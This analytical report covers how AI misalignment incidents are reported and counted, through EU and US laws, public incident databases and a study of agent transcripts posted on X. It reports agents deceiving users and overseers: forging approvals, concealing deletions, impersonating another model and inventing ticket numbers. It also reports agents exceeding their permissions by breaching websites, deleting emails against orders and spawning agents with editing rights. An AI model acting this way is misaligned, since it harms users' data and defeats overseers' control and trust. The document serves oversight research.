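METR is also unusual in working inside both companies, so it could notice that two competing models had developed the same failure, as a reference laboratory does when two hospitals send it the same strain. It could warn either company only if its confidentiality terms allowed it, so both agreements should make an explicit exception for serious failures that the models share.

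## What the law requires developers to report

A legal duty to report should matter most when a company would rather stay silent. By December 2026, the European Union and California required developers of the most powerful AI models to report, and laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect at the start of 2027. China has had a reporting rule since 2023, but Wei and Heim describe it as a duty to report illegal content, which has little to do with misalignment.

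### The duties in force and those on the way

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents under two articles. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most powerful ones. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

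The reporting duty for high-risk systems was due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But in July the EU amended the Act with a regulation known as the AI Omnibus. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that this delays most obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, partly to allow time to finish technical standards. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as applying to Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it may formally have started on time. However, Chapter III also contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so few companies are likely to report under Article 73 before the end of 2027.

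Article 55 already requires reports "without undue delay", and the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets firmer deadlines and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of reportable events. The Commission has also said that these breaches are reportable, but its guidance isn't binding, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

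California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm (the law defines such risks by outcomes like more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage)
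- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use essentially the same definition but shorten the deadline.

Two bills in Congress differ on whether reporting should be compulsory. H.R. 9333, introduced on 18 June 2026, would create a voluntary programme at NIST. A proposed replacement text, U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on an AI system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition requires neither harm nor intent to harm. H.R. 9477, introduced a week later, would make reporting compulsory for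 designated developers. According to PYMNTS, the events covered by the bill include attempts by a model to evade human oversight. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* lists penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day a separate offence.

| Law or bill | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Who else sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption | National authorities, or the AI Office if the provider also made the underlying model | No duty to publish |
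| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Providers of the most powerful general models | Serious incident; the code adds cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency services office; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
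| RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois), from 2027 | Frontier developers | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | State authorities | RAISE: no duty to publish |
| H.R. 9333 (bill) | Anyone who volunteers | Flaw, with or without harm | None | National database | NIST would help set norms for disclosure |
| H.R. 9477 (bill) | Designated developers | Listed dangerous behaviours and security failures | 7 days | Commerce Department; Congress for the gravest | Shielded from public disclosure |

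The European reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that no one has a mandate to combine them or share them publicly. A developer whose model has a fault might therefore never hear that another developer has already reported the same one.

### Two cases

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's project files against instructions and tells the customer that nothing has changed. In a second case, a chatbot slightly misleads users in thousands of conversations, similar to the calculator hacking that OpenAI found in GPT-5.1. At the rate OpenAI measured, 10 million replies a day would include about 3,500 such cases.

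| Law or bill | Deleted files, concealed | Mild deception in thousands of chats |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Only if the agent is part of a high-risk system and the harm is serious | Very unlikely |
| Article 55 | Only if the loss is serious harm to property | Very unlikely |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | No | No |
| H.R. 9333 | Yes, if someone volunteers it | Yes, if someone volunteers it |
| H.R. 9477 | Possibly, if hiding the deletion counts as evading oversight | Probably not |

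The concealed deletion resembles the incidents in California's fourth category but doesn't qualify, because the agent deceived a customer, not its developer, and one lost project doesn't show a greater risk of catastrophe. In Europe, the duty to report would depend on what the files were worth and perhaps on whether the customer had a backup. The developer may also not know about the deletion, and Article 55 doesn't require the business that deployed the agent to report it.

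The laws in force don't require developers to report the chatbot's deception because they cover only serious events, and no single conversation contains one. The code of practice directs developers to monitor their models after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it specifies no method for analysing the results, so two developers could monitor the same failure and reach different conclusions about whether it was growing.

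Waiting for serious harm before reporting has much the same effect as checking a very small sample. If one deletion in 1,000 causes serious harm, the sampling rule gives a 95% chance of at least one reportable event only after about 3,000 deletions. At ten deletions a day, that takes 300 days, and the reporting deadline starts only after that. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system for spotting harmful patterns. The duty could give early warning of failures that often cause serious harm, but hardly of other failures.

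Commentators also disagree about which actual incidents count as serious. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably didn't cover the breach, because nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure failed.

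Independent researchers revealed a May incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry, and alleged that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm this and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company had filed no formal report. If OpenAI was right, it probably had nothing to report, but regulators had to rely on the company's own judgement of an event that outsiders had discovered.

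### Whether the EU rules cover laboratory tests

Both the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's similar incidents happened during tests. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a test that was supposed to stay in a closed environment but reached real companies.

The European Commission told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) similarly argues that the EU AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, centred on when a company puts something on the market.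 He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before that.

The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because a duty to manage the risk of losing control of a model would achieve little if it began only at release. But the Commission's strongest remedies are to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which presupposes that the model is already on the market. The dispute matters for surveillance because a developer's own staff are often the first to use a new model. If the exemption covers their use, developers could lawfully withhold the earliest cases.

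The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that it was in talks with both companies by 31 July. Both then handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

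On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A case on that basis might settle whether the Act covers testing, but the reporting threshold could remain unclear.

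### How the law treats named infections

Public health law often requires a report before anyone knows whether serious harm will follow. In England, a laboratory that identifies a listed organism must notify UKHSA, normally within seven days. Doctors must report suspected cases of listed diseases without waiting for a laboratory to confirm them. Governments must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild poliovirus, or human flu caused by a new subtype.

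Doctors and laboratories must report certain infections based on what they find, so they must report mild cases too. The AI equivalent would be a list of behaviours that developers must report whatever the outcome, such as an AI system switching off a monitor, taking login credentials without permission, or hiding a forbidden deletion. Developers would have to report the hidden deletion even if the customer had a backup. H.R. 9477 comes closest to this approach.

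A list of reportable failures can't include one that nobody has thought of, just as a test for known resistance genes can't detect unknown ones. English law partly deals with this by also requiring doctors to report unlisted infections that they suspect could cause significant harm. An AI law could add a similar clause, but developers might interpret it as narrowly as possible because they would be reporting faults in their own products.

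### How wide the duty should be

The best argument for narrow reporting duties is that broad ones could send a regulator far more reports than it can read. If the law required a report for every moderate-severity alert about OpenAI's internal coding agents, OpenAI would file about 200 a month for those agents alone, many of them caused by staff tests. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act in the European Parliament, told Soares that the AI Office already needs more resources and technical expertise.

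Developers' figures would also be hard to compare if they had to report "misalignment" before agreeing on what it meant. H.R. 9333 would have NIST bring experts together to define nine terms, including "failure modes", "hazards" and "adverse events", and report back to Congress within three years. McGregor likes the bill's focus on definitions and voluntary reporting, which fits his advice to start with security incidents.

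Supporters of wider reporting duties can point out that the present ones catch little. Fischer and Presta write that no AI escape so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws. Without a clear duty, companies also decide when to report incidents. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the news to a general public inbox. Researchers at Georgetown University have called for comprehensive tracking and mandatory reporting of AI incidents (Mitchell, 2025, *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks*).

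Wider reporting duties could also bring in reports from more sources. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that American aviation's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%. Businesses that deploy AI agents could fill gaps in a similar way.

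The risk of overload is a good reason not to require a separate report on every suspicious conversation, but a law could still capture the overall pattern by requiring immediate reports for a short list of behaviours and monthly totals for milder failures. The totals would have to include the number of conversations checked, the model version and the case definition, or a developer that searched more thoroughly would appear to have a worse model. They would also need to reach other developers within weeks, because many of the models would have been replaced by the time a yearly summary like California's arrived.

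## AI incident databases compared on coverage and timeliness

Most legally required reports go to a regulator, which usually has no duty to publish them. Outsiders therefore depend on public AI incident databases to learn what is going wrong with deployed AI. These databases draw mostly on the news, so they resemble the networks that scan newspapers for disease outbreaks more than the laboratories that test for antimicrobial resistance.

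### How an event gets in

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and an editor decides whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors: Was there a specific event? Did it involve an identifiable AI system? Did the system help cause it? Did it do harm, or nearly do so? Is the evidence adequate? To judge the system's role, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

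Editors treat each article as evidence about an event. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates months later, editors attach the regulator's notice to the existing record. Warnings about harm that hasn't happened yet go into a separate category, "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that a backlog of such warnings had built up in the review queue by 2022 because the database's definition of an incident requires an event.

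By spring 2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, 934 of them anonymous and the rest from 123 named contributors. The database's staff told Mengesha and colleagues that most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about, though some run searches. A few people submit many of the incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025) report in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that Daniel Atherton, who co-wrote the current guide, had submitted 149 of the 657 incidents by May 2024.

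The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses software instead. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A commercial news service groups articles about the same happening into an "event". About 1,000 events a day involve AI.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
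3. The models classify each article separately, and the most common answer decides the label for the event.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as severity, using up to three articles.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD counts an event as an incident if AI directly or indirectly led to harm, and as a hazard if it plausibly could. The public can't submit events yet, but the OECD is developing a way for them to. One passage of its methodology gives an average of 10 new entries a day, and another gives 30. The total rose from about 18,100 on 4 October 2026, according to the OECD, to about 18,489 on 19 October, an average of 26 a day.

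The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication, but its scope is wider. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) found entries about smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre and industrial waste from a Microsoft one. They argue that these aren't AI incidents, because no AI application caused them. Anyone looking for misalignment would have to remove such entries, though they are useful for studying AI's environmental impact.

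The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify every AIID entry by type of risk, cause and severity of harm. It adds no incidents of its own, so it misses any event that the AIID misses.

The AI Vulnerability Database, a specialised collection, listed about 40 weaknesses in AI systems in September 2024. Confidential collections, such as the one the American non-profit MITRE runs for AI security incidents, could contain cases that never reach the news, but outsiders can't compare their coverage with that of the public lists.

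| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Event in which AI led to one of a set of listed harms; "hazards" are separate | Sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | Same as AIID |
| Source | Mostly news; also court filings, academic papers and social media | News | Mostly news | AIID entries |
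| Who may submit | Anyone | Nobody yet | Anyone | Nobody |
| Size in spring 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | No figure found | Same as AIID |
| Latest size found | Incident number 1828 (mid-November 2026) | About 18,489 incidents and hazards (19 October 2026) | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) | Same as AIID |
| Languages | Mostly English; contributors translate some sources | World news | No figure found; 47% of incidents were American in 2024 | Same as AIID |
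| Duplicates | Editors combine articles about one event | Software combines them, but many duplicates remain | Reviewers check entries | Same as AIID |
| Severity | No field for it | A language model assigns it | No field for it | A language model scores 13 kinds of harm |
| Bulk download | Yes, weekly | No; 100 results at a time | Yes, but only premium members get the data on harms | Interactive charts |
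| Typical delay | No published figure; from days to years | No published figure; designed to process events within four days | No published figure | At least the AIID's delay |

These databases may not be permanent. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that incident databases have relied mainly on volunteers, irregular donations and reports from the public.

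### Double counting and false entries

The OECD monitor has about ten times as many entries as the AIID, but it had fewer of the individual cases that Mengesha and colleagues looked for. They searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with American users. For 2025 they found 77 matching entries in the OECD monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. The AIID had 12 matching entries, six of which were individual cases. The comparison covers only one kind of harm, and they searched the two databases in slightly different ways, so the ratio may be different for other harms.

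Duplicates arise partly because the OECD software adds articles to an event for only four days. Suppose an agent deletes a company's database in March, the company sues in June, and a court rules in November. AIID editors would attach articles about all three events to the March incident. The OECD software compares new events with old ones, but the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries.

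The software can also record a summary of many incidents as a single incident. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British-funded project that counts AI incidents from public posts, found more than 300 in July 2026. In August, the monitor logged a news story about the project as one incident, listed by OECD as *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. If some of the 300 already had their own entries, the monitor has counted them twice, and the rest share a single entry. The same month, the monitor added one entry for a security company's annual report on cyberattacks, listed by OECD as *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems* (2026). In September, it added one for a study of AI agents in a simulation, listed as "AI Agents Develop Opaque Communication".

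Hazards are even harder to interpret. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had 16 entries dated 19 October 2026, six of them hazards. These concerned a YouTube feature on trial, Microsoft's launch of a security product, warnings from Elon Musk and other AI leaders, a federal ban on the Chinese company DeepSeek, a planned data centre in Nova Scotia, and a senator's objection to AI robocalls. None describes an AI system going wrong. All six may fit OECD's definition of a hazard, since each involves harm that could plausibly happen, but a rise in such entries could just mean that people were more worried. OECD does label the monitor an "automated media discourse monitor", which is a fair description.

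AIID editors avoid most duplicates, but the entries vary widely in how much harm they cover. One covers a Taiwanese group that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people, and another covers an Ontario woman who lost $14,000. Of the 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm, three described safety tests and three described a general pattern. A language model estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all from two of the general entries. Anyone adding up harms across the database should therefore look at the largest entries first.

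A count may also rise because editors searched harder. The AIID added 101 incident numbers from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 108 in the following three months (Atherton's next roundup). From May to July 2026 it added 148, at least 15 of which concern Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of faked videos around the country's election prompted a search back through local news. The Kosovo entries record cases that the foreign press had mostly ignored, but they don't show that AI incidents had become more common there.

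Totals can also change without any new incidents. The OECD has been reclassifying entries from before November 2024 with its current method, and AIID editors sometimes merge duplicate records. Researchers who use either database should save a dated copy, because they may not be able to reproduce their figures later.

### How long entries take

No one appears to have published a measurement of the delay between an event and its entry in any of these databases, but the AIID provides enough dates to calculate it for some events.

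| Event | Date of event | News or official report | AIID entry | Delay from event to entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless bus hits a wall in Toyooka, Japan | 9 November 2026 | 9 November | 14 November | 5 days |
| OpenAI models breach Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | – | 15–31 July | 4–20 days |
| Agents in a safety test attack the website of Epoch AI, a research group | Late October 2026 | – | 15 November | 2–4 weeks |
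| Agent tries to delete the emails of Meta's AI alignment director despite orders to stop | 23 February 2026 | – | 4 June–31 July | 101–158 days |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview posts details of an exploit on public websites | 7 April 2026 | – | 24–31 July | 108–115 days |
| Taiwanese group runs romance scams with voice-changing software | From 2022 | 2 September 2026 | 14 November 2026 | About four years; 73 days from the news report |

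Three of the entry dates come from the front page of the AI Incident Database in mid-November 2026. They seem to be dates of entry, not publication, because the story about the Taiwanese group appeared on 2 September but is dated 14 November. The other three are estimates from Atherton's roundup, and they assume that editors number incidents in the order they create them. For example, the Hugging Face breach is incident 1604, and it was in the batch that ended on 31 July. Incident 1596 happened on 15 July, so the breach must have been entered between those two dates.

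The same method gives a minimum delay for all 11 incidents in that batch that Atherton groups under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. At least six entered the database more than a month after their recorded date, and at least three took more than 100 days. The true delays could be longer, because editors use the date of a lawsuit or news report if they can't establish when the event happened.

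Some entries are added years late because an editor has searched old news. In spring 2026, for example, the AI Incident Database added an entry on a 2023 manipulated video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić. Such entries are useful for research but would distort the mean delay, so the median would be a better measure. A database could easily publish the median if it displayed the dates of the event, the first news report and the database entry for every incident.

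The OECD monitor should be faster, because its software runs every day on events that are one to four days old. These figures describe the system's design rather than its measured performance. They also leave out the time before a journalist hears about an event, which was about four years in the Taiwanese case. For an agent that hides its mistakes, this wait is probably the longest part of the delay, and faster software can't shorten it.

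### Estimating what all the lists miss

Epidemiologists can use the overlap between two lists of cases to estimate how many cases are missing from both. The method is called capture-recapture, after a way of counting wild animals by marking and releasing some, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose that list A has 60 incidents, list B has 40, and 24 incidents are on both. List B therefore includes 24 of the 60 incidents on list A, or 40%. If an incident's chance of being on B is the same whether or not it is on A, then B should include about 40% of all incidents, and the total is about 100. In general, with *a* incidents on one list, *b* on the other and *m* on both, the estimated total is

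N = ab / m

The two lists together contain 76 different incidents, so about 24 are on neither.

The calculation badly underestimates the total if both lists depend on the news. Suppose that 1,000 incidents happened, but journalists reported only 100 of them. List A picks up 60% of the reported incidents and list B picks up 40%, independently of each other. Neither picks up any of the other 900. The lists again have 60 and 40 incidents, with 24 on both, and the formula again gives a total of 100. That is the number of incidents that reached the news, only a tenth of those that happened. If lists of the same sizes had drawn independently on all 1,000 incidents, only two or three would have been on both.

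The AIID and the OECD monitor are in roughly this position, because they probably share many sources. AIAAIC and the AIID are linked more directly. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had supplied 25 of the AIID's incidents by May 2024. The MIT tracker would make an even worse second list because it contains the same incidents as the AIID, so the formula would give an estimate of zero missed incidents.

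Missed matches between the lists make the estimate too high. If analysts miss half of the shared incidents because the titles differ, the overlap in the example falls from 24 to 12 and the estimated total doubles to 200. Unrecognised duplicates on either list also raise the estimate. An analyst who applied the formula to the public databases as they stand would therefore combine these errors with another that makes the total too low.

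A developer could use the method more reliably on its own data, because it could review a random sample of conversations, which wouldn't favour those that led to a complaint. Suppose reviewers find 50 failures in the sample, and users had complained about five of them. Complaints then seem to reveal about 10% of failures. But reviewers and users may both overlook the same well-hidden failures, in which case the true figure would be below 10%.

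### Common reporting formats

The databases would be easier to compare if they recorded the same information. In 2024 the AIID and AIAAIC had only six fields in common: an identifier, title, description, date, developer and deployer. Agarwal and Nene propose a shared format with 30 fields, four of which hold private details about the submission. New fields include the incident's severity and causes, and the version of the AI application. The version may be the most useful addition for misalignment, because without it a developer doesn't know which model to rerun, and outsiders can't tell whether an update fixed the problem.

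The OECD has developed a common reporting framework, which it also plans to use for public submissions. According to McGregor, the framework draws on the AIID's work and has led the European standards body ETSI and the international body ISO to start work on incident standards. McGregor also warns that security and product safety specialists need different things from a report. For example, a security team may want to keep an exploit's details private until there is a fix, while people harmed by a product want the facts published. A shared core with separate sections for each field would probably work better than one long form.

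Even when a database has a severity field, people may not fill it in consistently. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After the experts settled their differences, the team compared ratings from eight language models with the agreed ratings. Several models matched the agreed severity ratings at least as well as the experts had originally matched each other, but 0.31 is a low score to match.

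The models did much worse at assigning the EU AI Act's levels of risk. Four of the eight agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict. After the team rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five of the tracker's classifications. But the team tested the instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them, so the result may not hold for other incidents. MIT plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

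### Misalignment in the databases

Few of the incidents in these databases involve misalignment. Of the 11 agent and security incidents that the AIID added from May to July 2026, three look like misalignment from their titles: the Hugging Face breach, the exploit that Claude Mythos Preview posted, and the attempt to delete emails. Most of the others are misuse, such as ransomware and phishing. Some of the 11 entries about chatbots may also qualify, including one in which GPT-4o allegedly reinforced a man's delusions before he attempted suicide. The same batch had 27 entries on scams and impersonation and 25 on political influence.

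Reported incidents have shifted further towards misuse. MIT's tracker shows that the share of incidents that someone caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents. The number of AI failures could still have risen if the number of convincing fakes rose faster. Journalists can also find a fake video of a prime minister much more easily than an agent's false report to one customer.

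Mengesha and colleagues describe six conditions that an incident must meet to reach a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the incident must fit its scope. If each condition excluded half of the remaining incidents, only one in 64 would get in. Far fewer than half of hidden deletions would probably meet the first two conditions, because a customer may not notice that a file has gone, or may blame a colleague.

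Mengesha and colleagues estimate that in 2025 chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations with American users. The AIID had six individual cases. The estimate assumes that OpenAI's figures apply to every company's chatbots, so it could be well off. Even if it were 100 times too high, the database would have fewer than one case for every 6,000 such conversations.

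The AIID's rules exclude many early signs of misalignment, so a lack of entries is weak evidence that a model is safe. Editors normally leave out failures that occur only in tests, false answers that nobody relies on, and near misses in which a built-in safeguard worked as intended. An agent that tries to delete a customer's database but lacks permission would therefore probably not qualify, even though surveillance should catch that failure before an agent with wider permissions repeats it. The rules still make sense for a public record of harm, which would be much less useful if it included every software error.

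The databases are better at preserving evidence of open, dramatic failures. The AIID keeps the full text of its sources, so researchers can apply a new case definition to old incidents. There are only about 11 new agent incidents each quarter, so a developer could also read them all and check whether its own monitor would have caught them. Regulators could compare the entries with the reports they receive from companies and ask about any serious incident that appears only in the database.

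## Incidents found in transcripts posted online

People who use AI agents often post a screenshot when one does something strange, and few of those posts become news. The Loss of Control Observatory collects such posts from X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane and colleagues built the prototype and ran it on posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

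### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The team searched X with more than 1,000 keywords. A post had to mention AI and include an image or a public link to a chatbot conversation. It also had to contain either a word that suggested misconduct, such as "lie" or "without permission", or a sign of alarm, such as "yikes" or a skull emoji. The search returned 3,391,950 posts.

A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, then discarded 94.6% of these, leaving 183,420 posts. The paper's abstract calls these posts transcripts, but a post could reach this stage even if its attached picture didn't show a transcript.

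Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining posts and their images and gave each a score from 0 to 9. The team counted only posts that scored at least 5 and did not come from an experiment. There were 895 of these, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

| Score | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Irrelevant, unsupported, or open to an ordinary explanation | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence, but partial, of minor behaviour, or somewhat doubtful | 516 |
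| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of multi-step misalignment or notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

Only one incident scored 8, the one in which an agent attacked a matplotlib maintainer. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, so a threshold of 6 would have cut the total to 182.

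The score combines the quality of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so a clear screenshot of a small lie can score higher than a vague account of a disaster. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the incidents "scheming-related" because openly misaligned behaviour also counts.

One incident often produces many posts, so software first grouped posts with similarly worded summaries, which turned the 895 posts into 809 groups. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their wording was at least slightly similar, leaving 690. Finally, the team reviewed every group of three or more posts. The paper calls this step manual, although its software list names Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool. The review undid some bad merges, including one that had combined six different users' reports of Claude deleting their data, and brought the total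 to 698.

This review matters because 112 of the 895 posts were about one agent that deleted emails belonging to Meta's AI alignment director. But it also introduced errors. It counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, although by the paper's own descriptions, one retold an earlier database deletion, another followed up an earlier report of a wiped codebase, and a third was a round-up of several companies' agents. The database deletion also appears to be one that *Fortune* had reported in July 2025, three months before the study period. Such errors are probably too few to create the trend, but they show that the paper counts incidents by the date of the post rather than the date of the event.

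The team chose Claude by comparing nine models with two experts on 52 posts. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70 on a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements count more than small ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the nine models, with 0.77 against the experts' consensus.

Claude's 0.77 agreement with the consensus doesn't show that it scores posts better than a person would. The consensus was usually the average of two scores, which is less noisy than either score alone and so easier to agree with. The team also picked the best model using the same 52 posts that produced the 0.77, which slightly inflates the figure.

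A bigger problem is that this check can't show how many of the 698 incidents are real. The team chose the 52 posts to include examples of every behaviour it was looking for, whereas only about one in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more. If Claude wrongly gave a 5 to one ordinary post in 500, about 370 of the 895 reports would be false, and a check on 52 posts would probably miss an error that rare. A better test would be to draw 100 of the 698 incidents at random, ask the people who posted them for the full record, and count how many the records confirm.

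### What the agents did

In one incident, Claude wrote a message approving a deployment as if the user had sent it. It then deployed the website, deleted files, and told the user that they had approved the deployment. A Gemini agent that was only supposed to make plans started a second agent with permission to edit files. A user asked an agent running on the model Kimi to start Claude Opus, but the agent failed to do so and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Over several months, Grok told a user about review queues and ticket numbers that didn't exist.

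A single authentic transcript proves that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, and this is the study's best-supported contribution. A transcript can also reveal a recurring failure mode. Agents forged approvals again in the incidents behind the Observatory's summer figures, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. A developer could write a case definition for forged approvals and search its own logs for them.

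The researchers also found models that wrongly believed they were in a test. In one transcript, Gemini assumed that a real user was testing it and planned how to look objective.

Most of the harm was small or reversible, but some was serious. Claude Code destroyed a production system that held two and a half years of students' work, and an agent inside Amazon's cloud business caused a 13-hour outage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that poor understanding of instructions may explain the worst cases better than scheming. This is hard to reconcile with their scoring rule, under which a post should get less than 5 if an ordinary error is an equally likely explanation.

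### Whether behaviour is getting worse

The team found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. The Observatory has since published monthly counts, which rose from 158 incidents in June 2026 to 306 in July, according to *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网). DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a brief written by a language model, reports a record average of 11.3 incidents a day for the 30 days to 7 August.

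| Period | Incidents | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October–12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February–12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | about 339 | 11.3 |

The large, lasting rise happened between autumn and February. Headlines in August focused on the near-doubling from June to July, but if the Observatory counted the same way throughout, July only returned the rate to its late-winter level, and the August record was about 13% above that level.

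Several things besides worse behaviour could have caused the increase in incidents. The most obvious is that people gave agents more work. OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running agents, came out in November 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new models during the study. An agent with access to files can delete them, which a chatbot that only answers questions can't do, so a shift from chatbots to agents would produce more incidents even if agents didn't change.

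Users may also have become more willing to post, or better at supplying evidence. The matplotlib attack and the deleted emails both attracted wide attention in February, the study's last month. This publicity may have led other users to look harder at their own agents, and removing duplicate reports of each story doesn't correct for that. Publicity may have had a similar effect in July, when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face.

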